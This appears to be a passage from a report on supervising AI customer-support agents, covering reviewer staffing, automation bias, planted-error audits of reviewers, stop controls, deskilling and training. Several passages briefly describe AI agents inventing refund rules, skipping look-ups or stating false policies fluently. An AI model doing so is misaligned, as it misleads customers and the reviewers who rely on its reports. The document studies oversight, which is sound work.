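The AI assesses 94.5% of the trainees correctly, but a third of those it fails are competent (45 of 135). Better teaching raises this share because it leaves fewer trainees who should fail. If only 20 trainees were not competent and the AI's error rates stayed the same, it would fail 18 of them and 49 competent trainees, so 73% of its fails would be wrong.

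The table below compares three ways to look for the 55 errors. It assumes that 120 scores, 50 fails and 70 passes, are close to the pass mark, and that 30 of these fails and six of these passes are wrongful. The table's figures are upper limits because human reviewers also make mistakes.

| Check | Trainees checked | Wrongful fails it can find | Wrongful passes it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every fail | 135 | 45 | 0 |
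| Review scores near the pass mark | 120 | 30 | 6 |
| Observe everyone who passed at work | 865 | 0 | 10 |

Reviewing every fail protects trainees, and the law may require it in some cases. But it does not protect the customers the ten unprepared workers will serve.

Reviewing scores near the pass mark can find small errors of both kinds, but not large ones. If speech recognition mis-transcribed a whole call, a good trainee might score 20 points below the mark, and no reviewer would check the result. Neither kind of re-marking can find a wrong lesson if the reviewer uses the same faulty marking scheme.

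Observing people at work can reveal that a lesson was wrong, provided the observer checks their work against the policy, not the course. It can also show whether the test measured the right skill, which agreement with human raters can't establish. Direct evidence is scarce. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, found no study that followed learners from AI practice to real patients.

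But observation is expensive, and a few conversations are unlikely to include rare problems such as fraud. Simulated cases test those better. People may also work more carefully when someone is watching, so the observer should later read some of their unobserved conversations.

A reasonable combination is to review all 135 fails and the 70 passes closest to the pass mark. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 68 hours and could find 51 of the 55 errors. The other four are among the 795 trainees who passed comfortably. An instructor could watch each of those trainees briefly in their first week, and for longer if they skip a look-up or their customers often have to get back in touch.

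Observing work with customers normally can't identify trainees who were wrongly failed, because trainees who fail don't serve customers. A company could learn more about these errors by letting some trainees who narrowly failed handle simple requests, with an experienced worker approving each reply before it goes out. If most of these trainees do well, the pass mark is probably too high or the test is measuring the wrong thing.

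## Staffing supervision and keeping reviewers attentive

Support workers take over escalated conversations, reviewers read samples, and instructors re-mark tests. A company that doesn't estimate the hours this work takes in advance will probably notice them only when the queue gets long and reviewers start approving things they haven't read.

### How many people supervision needs

Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 conversations a day. It escalates 15% of them, and each escalation takes a support worker 8 minutes. Reviewers also read 5% of all conversations afterwards, at 3 minutes each.

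- Escalations: 1,500 × 8 minutes = 200 hours
- Samples: 500 × 3 minutes = 25 hours

The total is 225 hours a day. If each person has six productive hours after breaks, meetings and training, the company needs about 38 people at work (225 ÷ 6 = 37.5). If escalations double, it needs about 71. Doubling the sample instead would add only about four people.

The escalation rate therefore matters most, and it is hard to predict before launch. In the Alibaba experiment, workers took over nearly two-thirds of the AI's chats. At a rate of 65%, this company would need about 149 people. Eight minutes per chat is realistic, since Wang and colleagues report an average of 462 seconds. Workers can save hours by handling several chats at once, but earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that this slows replies and lowers quality.

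Requiring prior approval for everything would cost far more than sampling. Reading all 10,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 500 hours and require 84 people, not counting time spent on escalations.

Two agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 conversations a day and three minutes per review, the first would take 48 more hours of review each day, or eight people reviewing for six hours each. The system that needed less review probably gave better signals about which of its answers were wrong.

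### Why waiting times rise sharply

A team of 38 people with 37.5 people's worth of work would be busy 99% of the time. That would be fine if customers arrived at even intervals, but they arrive in bursts, and a team with so little idle time can't clear the backlog from one burst before the next.

If chats arrive at random and average eight minutes, a standard formula gives the average wait for a single worker as 8 × u ÷ (1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of time the worker is busy. The wait is 32 minutes at 80%, 72 minutes at 90% and 152 minutes at 95%. The five-point increase from 90% to 95% halves the worker's idle time and roughly doubles the wait.

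Large teams do better because whoever is free can take the next customer. The table applies the Erlang C formula, which call centres use for planning, to the 1,500 escalations spread over ten hours. This is enough work to keep 20 people constantly busy.

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait if escalations rise by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 6.1 minutes | Grows all day |
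| 22 | 91% | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 24 | 83% | 36 seconds | 68 seconds |

Real days have peaks, which the formula leaves out, so a real team would need more people than this at its busiest hours.

Spare capacity requires fewer extra staff than it seems to, because reviewers can check sampled conversations when no escalated customers are waiting. Keeping 24 people on duty for ten hours provides 240 hours. Escalations use 200, which leaves 40 for the 25 hours of samples. If each person provides six productive hours, the company needs 40 people, only two more than in the first calculation.

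Managers may cancel sample reviews on busy days. Those may be the days when the reviews matter most, because a fault in the AI agent can cause a rush of escalations. The company should set a minimum number of samples for reviewers to read, however long the queue is.

### How review becomes routine approval

Reviewers may not check drafts carefully even when they have enough time. If 2% of drafts contain an error and a reviewer reads 20 an hour, she will see an error about once every two and a half hours. She could approve every draft without reading it and be right 98% of the time.

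*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar incentive on AI reviewers checking financial briefs. Their instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only when the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewers checked more when the researchers told them errors were more common. The paper notes that these results are not direct evidence about people, but human reviewers face the same trade-off whenever checking takes effort.

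Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe studies in which users treated a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. A language model can state an invented refund rule as smoothly as a real one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about.

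Time targets add to this. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If a manager counts drafts per hour, a reviewer will look less productive each time she opens an order record.

The design of the approval screen can have the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A company makes agreeing easier than correcting if approval takes one click but rejection requires a written reason and a new reply.

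Reviewers also have little reason to object if their objections change nothing. When a manager reverses most rejections or counts them as delays, a sensible reviewer will learn to approve.

Automation bias has two forms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she approves a refund that the AI got wrong. She makes an error of omission when a customer complained about two things, the AI's draft answers only one, and she doesn't notice.

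Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, about 7% of all assessments. The experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but made the errors larger.

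*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a specific fault. A support reviewer does much the same when she rereads a reply for tone without looking up the customer's order.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

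Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve its decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

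| People and AI together, compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In one of the experiments, which illustrates the last two rows, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people working with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people working with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

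The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They did better when creating something (0.19), although this gain wasn't statistically significant. Approving or refusing a refund is a choice between fixed options, while improving a letter to a bereaved customer is closer to creating something.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35), though the second figure comes from only 171 results. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data probably contain some mistakes.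 But the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes the common pattern more believable.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That fits the earlier suggestion to let the AI agent freeze a card while a person decides the dispute. However, the researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

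Both analyses measure average performance, but a supervisor may be there to prevent a rare but serious error. A reviewer who wrongly refuses ten $20 refunds and stops one wrongful payment of $4,000 makes the system less accurate but still saves the company money. The averages are a reason not to have people second-guess every routine decision that an AI already makes better than they do.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

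One explanation for these losses is that people stop trying when the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' answers.

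Each recruiter randomly received an AI that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The main results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | Worse AI (75%) | Good AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | About 75.4% | About 74.4% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | About 30 seconds | About 19 seconds |

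The difference in time is clear, but chance could easily explain the difference in correct decisions between the worse and the good AI (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua's claim that the worse AI led to greater accuracy depends on a second measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence. On that measure, the group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

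Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the good AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it. Their changes lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the two groups' instructions also differed in wording, such as whether the AI had performed "well" or "very well". He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

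Dell'Acqua theorizes that people check an AI's answer only when they doubt it enough to justify the effort. They doubt a more accurate AI less, so they check less and miss some of its remaining errors. But his mathematical model assumes that anyone who makes the effort always gets the right answer, whereas recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Extra effort from such reviewers may do little good.

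So the experiment supports only the conclusion that people check an AI's work less carefully when they believe the AI is good. It doesn't give a company reason to choose a worse agent to keep its reviewers attentive. The company should expect its reviewers' catch rate to fall after a successful upgrade, and should measure it again.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often miss errors. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have struggled to defend. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

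The same could happen in a support department. Suppose an AI agent wrongly refuses 10% of hardship requests, and the company responds to criticism by having a person approve each decision. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, the company still wrongly refuses 7% of requests, now with an employee's name on each refusal.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and approve or reject it through a democratic process.

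One reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which an organisation can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four requirements for an overseer: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that good design can make oversight effective. It judges oversight by whether it reduces harm, counting the harm that people cause by intervening.

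Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of Green's diagnosis and also argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They still want to keep people involved, with better tools and working conditions. They base their argument on related research and did not test these changes.

These replies answer the claim that human oversight can't work, but they don show that it works in any particular company. On that point they are closer to Green than they first seem, because he also accepts oversight backed by evidence. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who must provide the evidence and when. Green's position is more convincing here, because a company that measures oversight only after launch is testing its reviewers on real customers.

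The public doesn't vote on a company's software, but the company can still adopt the first half of his proposal by refusing to count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured what she catches. If she catches too little, the company should repair or restrict the agent instead of adding another reviewer. Removing people altogether would leave a customer whom the agent wrongly refused with nobody able to change the result.

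### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known mistakes into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The mistakes can be invented or taken from past cases that experts have judged again with plenty of time. Reviewers should encounter them during their normal workload, because a test in quiet conditions would measure only their best performance.

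Suppose reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

If 1,000 drafts contain 20 errors, reviewers with a 60% catch rate would find 12 and miss 8. Across the interval for the catch rate, they would miss between about 5 and 11.

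As with the cost rule, the overall figure can hide a weakness on expensive mistakes. Reviewers who find 24 of 25 planted wrong names but only 6 of 25 policy breaches still score 60%. The company should therefore plant errors that copy the agent's real mistakes and report results for the expensive types separately.

Planting too many errors also distorts the result. Adding 50 to those 1,000 drafts would raise the error rate from 2% to nearly 7%, and reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder. Spreading the same 50 across 10,000 drafts would raise the rate only to about 2.5%.

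Software must stop the planted drafts from reaching customers even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the tests take place, but not which drafts are tests. Managers shouldn't rank individual reviewers on a small number of tests. If ten reviewers each get five planted errors and all have a true catch rate of 60%, about three will catch two or fewer by chance.

The company also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct drafts, or it may reward people who reject everything. To check this, an experienced colleague can judge a sample of rejected and approved drafts without knowing what the reviewer decided.

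### Comparing the remedies

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. It also takes more time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. It makes sense for a $400 disputed charge or a trainee's final assessment, but seldom for a delivery question. A company could also use it on a random tenth of approvals to measure how often reviewers and the AI disagree when neither has influenced the other.

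Research on mental workload supports smaller queues, and time pressure made the medical experts' errors larger, but more time alone doesn't make people check. Dell'Acqua hired his recruiters for an hour, which allowed about 80 seconds per application, but those with the good AI used only 19. A company that shortens the queue should also drop its target for drafts per hour and see whether reviewers open more records.

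A better display does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task. For a refund, checking is easier if the order record and the relevant rule appear beside the draft, where a reviewer can compare them in seconds.

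Only indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to give a reason for approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but reviewers are barely held accountable if they can just write "looks fine". A useful reason names the evidence, such as the delivery date that makes the customer eligible. Approving should take at least as much effort as rejecting, because the 2,784-person experiment suggests that people will otherwise avoid the choice that takes more work.

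Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise fatigue. This is reasonable, but they cite no trial showing that rotation raises the catch rate. Dell'Acqua's results changed little between the first and second halves of the main task, but the task took less than an hour, which is too short to show much about a full shift. The company could easily test rotation with planted errors. It could compare catch rates in the first and fourth hours of review, then move people to other work when the rate falls. Mixed roles like Alibaba's already provide some of this variety.

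No trial has tested protected authority to stop the system either, but its value depends less on psychology. As in Meta's account recovery failure, correcting cases one at a time doesn't protect the next customer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the powers involved: stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to tools and reversing actions that haven't yet taken effect. The company should record who holds these powers on each shift and promise that nobody will be penalized for an honest false alarm.

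That promise means little if stopping the agent would overwhelm the team. In the staffing example, the agent settles 8,500 conversations a day without help. Handling those at eight minutes each would take 189 more people, so a supervisor would hesitate to stop the agent even with full permission. She needs narrower controls, such as one that stops refunds while the agent keeps answering delivery questions, and a callback list for customers who have to wait.

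## Training supervisors and preserving their skills

A supervisor who can stop refunds has to recognise when a refund is wrong. Most people who can do that today learned by handling refunds themselves. Once an AI agent handles refunds, the company needs another way to teach new supervisors and has to keep experienced ones in practice.

### What a supervisor must know

Above all, supervisors need to know how to do the work they supervise. A reviewer who has never settled a disputed charge can judge whether a draft reads well, but not whether the merchant's evidence answers the customer's complaint. Reviewers should be able to work from the records and the policy alone to settle every kind of request they approve. Likewise, an instructor who supervises an AI tutor should be able to score a trainee's role-play before seeing the tutor's score.

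The supervisor also has to know which mistakes this particular AI makes. If it tends to invent rules or skip look-ups, as some of the systems described earlier did, she should check the policy page and the action log before the wording.

A supervisor has to know the limits of her authority before a customer is waiting. That includes the largest refund she can approve, whom to call about a larger one, and which functions she can switch off without asking.

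Recovering a failed conversation is a separate skill. Suppose an AI agent has told a customer three times to check the plug on a coffee machine with a cracked tank. The worker who takes over should confirm the problem with the customer, admit that the earlier advice was wrong, and then approve the refund or say when someone will decide. Training should concentrate on that last step. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, workers who took over after a frustration alert stayed sympathetic but did less to solve the problem, so teaching them to apologise better would probably not address the weakness.

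### The loss of beginner work

Support departments used to train supervisors mostly without planning to. New workers started with questions about passwords and delivery dates, learned what a normal case looks like, and then moved on to disputes. AI now takes the simple requests first because they are the safest to automate, so a beginner's first conversation may be with a customer whose problem the AI has already failed to resolve.

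In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used data on 5,172 support workers at a large business-software company. Half of all chats were about payroll and taxes or account access and management. If an AI agent took over those chats, new workers would start with problems such as international tax treaties. They would see more of the difficult cases than before, but fewer of the ordinary ones that help them notice when something is unusual.

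Staff turnover makes training expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a team of 40 would need 24 replacements a year. Workers without AI took eight to ten months to go from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5. If each replacement took eight months, about 16 of the 40 would still be learning at any time (24 × 8 ÷ 12).

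A company that hires only experienced people relies on other companies to train them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a company invests in its workers' skills. In the model, keeping workers involved in tasks that AI does better reduces output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. If workers can't leave, the company invests most in the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If they can leave and care about learning, it may invest most in workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because the chance to learn attracts them. This theoretical result suggests that a department competing for good staff could neglect its beginners.

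It is less clear that AI has already reduced the number of entry-level jobs. Employment has fallen among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but according to a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may also have contributed, and hiring in these jobs began to fall before ChatGPT appeared.

Nearly 80% of the service organisations surveyed by Gartner (2026) plan to move at least some support workers into new roles. Those workers learned the job before AI began handling simple requests, so a shortage of skilled supervisors may not appear until these workers leave.

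### AI suggestions for support workers

The tool in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study used GPT-3, an early language model, to suggest replies and link to technical documents. The AI company had trained the model further on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. Support workers still wrote to customers themselves and followed an average of 38% of the suggestions.

The software company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared how each worker's results changed after getting the tool with how results changed among workers who didn't yet have it. This evidence is observational because managers chose who got access and when. An earlier pilot assigned about 50 workers at random and gave similar results, but the researchers had no data identifying its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other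 workers who lacked the tool. That comparison loses most of the benefit of randomisation.

Access to the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth became no more productive and had slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. After two months, new workers who had the tool from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour.

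Their speed with the AI's help doesn't show that they are ready to supervise it.

The best workers, whom a company would probably choose as supervisors, may need a different arrangement. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba with an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and solution at the start of a chat. On average, workers became faster and got better ratings, but just as many customers returned with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers returned.

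The top workers used and trusted the assistant less, so over-reliance probably doesn't explain that decline. When they used it, they spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly. A company could therefore make such tools optional for its best workers. The experiment measured their results with the assistant available, so it can't show whether their own skills changed.

The way AI is used can also reverse which workers benefit. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 40 salespeople in which AI helped the more skilled most, while the less skilled reported stress and lower morale. The review suggests that AI helps less skilled workers when it advises them during the conversation, but not when it works as a filter in the background. An AI agent that passes on only the problems it can't solve is more like a filter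 than an adviser.

### What happened when the tool stopped working

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how workers performed during outages of the tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Workers' chats during outages were about 15–25% shorter than before they had the tool, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions rather than merely copying them. Workers improved little if an outage came after one month with the tool, but were faster if it came after three.

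The outage result suggests that workers had learned something, but the estimates are noisy. Chats were only 10–15% shorter when the tool was working, a smaller drop than during outages. Losing the tool is unlikely to have made workers faster, so chance or an easier mix of chats probably explains part of the outage result.

The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem. The gain appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, and they may simply have been keener to learn. Those who often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

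The result applies to a tool that showed people good answers while they did the work. An AI agent that settles a refund by itself gives beginners nothing to copy, so a company can't expect them to learn from it in the same way.

A randomised trial with thousands of sales and support workers may provide better evidence (Bloom and Moore, 2026, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*). Its registration lists "subsequent learning" among the outcomes but has no results yet. Longer-term effects will be harder to measure because the company gave everyone the tools after several quarters.

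### Failing to learn a skill

Relying on AI may keep beginners from learning a skill and cause experienced workers to lose one. The clearest randomised evidence on beginners comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

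The group using AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to supervision. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

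Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything scored 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts scored 65%, and two who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. The groups were tiny, and Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits, so more capable programmers may simply have asked better questions.

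The programmers had been told to work as fast as they could, and they took the quiz right after the tasks. The study therefore can't show whether the gap would last or what would happen with months of practice. But Shen and Tamkin cite a similar result from Wiles and colleagues. Consultants did better technical work with AI but lost the advantage when they lost access to it.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the outage results. The support workers saw many suggestions over several months and had to finish each conversation themselves, while some programmers could paste in a complete answer. The studies also measured different things, and a worker can become faster without understanding the problem any better.

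### Losing a skill already held

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of an existing skill through disuse. The most cited evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

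*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

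The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published criticisms that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

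A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but after they stopped, their results were no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences in patients and doctors.

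The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out some loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the comparison wasn't randomised. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish centres still used it routinely during the period of the later unaided examinations. Doctors who keep switching between working with and without AI may look less carefully when it is off, without having lost the ability.

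Comparable studies of experienced support workers are hard to find, so a company can't assume that its reviewers will either lose or keep their skills.

### Workers left with the hardest customers

If AI takes the easy requests, support workers may spend all day on difficult or angry customers. *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout* (Pasto, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues that this is already causing burnout. *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026) describes callers who are extremely frustrated by the time they get past a chatbot. These accounts are plausible, but they don't measure how much harder the work has become.

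The research is limited. Lee's *S. Korea* (2026) reports a Korean study which found that working conditions worsened and emotional labour increased after call centres adopted AI. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) reports, from interviews with 13 workers at a power company, that AI reduced typing and memorising but added psychological strain and new things to learn. A trade report by Outsource Accelerator cites a Gartner finding that 60% of workers don't want more complex tasks, but this measures preference rather than fatigue.

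More encouragingly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when workers had the AI tool, customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new workers quit. But the tool didn't take over any conversations, so workers still handled the easy ones.

Nobody seems to have run a trial that isolates the effect of giving workers a harder mix of conversations. A company could randomly assign some workers only escalated conversations and others a mix that includes simple requests. After three months, it could compare the two groups' resignations, sick days and repeat contact rates.

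### A training programme

The programme below includes measures with some evidence behind them and others based on reasoning. The amounts are starting points that a company should adjust.

| Part | What people do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before supervision | Settle 50 cases of each type without AI before approving its drafts | Indirect, from the randomised study of programmers |
| Regular unaided cases | Settle about ten simple requests a day and a few hard ones a week | Mixed observational evidence from colonoscopy |
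| Real AI errors | Study ten past cases a week, some of them correct | Reasoning |
| Outage drills | Work for an hour each quarter with one AI function switched off | Reasoning |
| Unaided tests | Settle 20 closed cases twice a year | Measures skill, but nobody has shown that it preserves it |

Singh, Ghosh and Dai describe similar measures already in use, such as working in AI-free settings, completing a minimum number of cases before getting access to the AI, and committing to a judgement before consulting it. This shows the measures are practical, but it doesn't show that they work.

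The strongest objection to having beginners handle cases before they supervise AI is that beginners in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study improved faster with AI from the start. A reasonable compromise is for a beginner to write her own answer first and then compare it with the AI's, so that she has to think but still sees a good example. An experienced colleague should approve her replies until she can work safely, since real customers are waiting for them.

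In the earlier staffing example, the AI agent settles 8,500 conversations a day. Sending 5% of them to people to handle without AI help would give each of the 40 workers about 11 simple requests a day. At four minutes each, these requests would take about 28 hours a day in total, or roughly five extra people. Beginners would get ordinary cases, experienced workers would stay in practice, and everyone would get a break from angry customers. Reviewers also need some hard cases, because answering delivery questions doesn't maintain their skill at settling disputes.

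Training should include real AI errors from the company's own logs, and the examples should be updated when the model changes. The reviewer should get the draft, the action log and the customer's records, say what, if anything, is wrong, and point to the evidence for it. She should then practise telling the customer about the error.

Feedback also needs to be detailed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that managers often just tell workers to reduce their handling time, when better advice would be to ask more questions before suggesting a solution. AI can help with this feedback while workers continue to handle the customers. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial company that used AI feedback on workers' performance to guide their training. Calls became 10% shorter and customer satisfaction rose slightly, though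 the company introduced the tool in stages, not at random. The study did not measure whether workers became better at checking an AI.

**Outage drills.** Switching off the whole agent would overwhelm the team, so a drill should switch off only one function. If refunds make up a tenth of the agent's 8,500 conversations, spread evenly over ten hours, a one-hour drill would send staff 85 refund requests. At eight minutes each, these would keep about 11 people busy for the hour, so the company should choose a quiet hour, bring in extra staff and offer callbacks.

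The drill should also test decisions workers would face in a real outage, such as putting fraud and lost accounts ahead of delivery questions, which a tracking page can answer. Afterwards, the company should check whether the off switch worked and whether workers could find the policy and records without the AI. It should also count how many requests they got wrong, because measuring only speed would repeat the weakness of the outage data.

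The company should run the first unaided test before it introduces the AI, because otherwise it has nothing to compare later scores with. It also has to make sure people work without AI during the tests. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and a clearer warning reduced this only to about 25%.

A 20-case test is too small to detect anything but a large decline in one person's accuracy. If a worker normally gets 90% right, comparing two tests of 20 cases each would reliably detect only a fall to about 54% or lower. Pooling 800 cases from 40 workers could detect a fall of about five percentage points, if errors are independent. To find out whether practice prevents a decline, the company could give a random half of its reviewers more unaided cases and compare the two halves.

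The right response to a low score depends on the reviewer's earlier score. A reviewer who used to settle disputed charges correctly probably needs more practice, which *AI as Teammate* calls the most straightforward remedy in principle. If she never could settle them correctly, she needs to learn the work from the beginning, and someone else should approve those cases until she has.

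## Auditing results and deciding when to expand or withdraw automation

To decide whether an AI agent should handle more or fewer requests, a company needs to know what happened to its customers after they used the agent. The containment rate, which is the figure companies usually have, is a poor guide to this.

### Why containment rate misleads

A customer who gives up counts toward the containment rate just as one who gets a refund does, so a company can raise the rate by improving the AI agent or, much more easily, by making it harder to reach a person.

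In the invented example below, two AI agents each handle 1,000 conversations. Agent B offers customers a person sooner.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ended without a person, solved | 650 | 670 |
| Ended without a person, customer gave up | 200 | 30 |
| Passed to a person, solved | 140 | 285 |
| Passed to a person, not solved | 10 | 15 |
| Containment rate | 85% | 70% |
| Problems solved | 79% | 95.5% |

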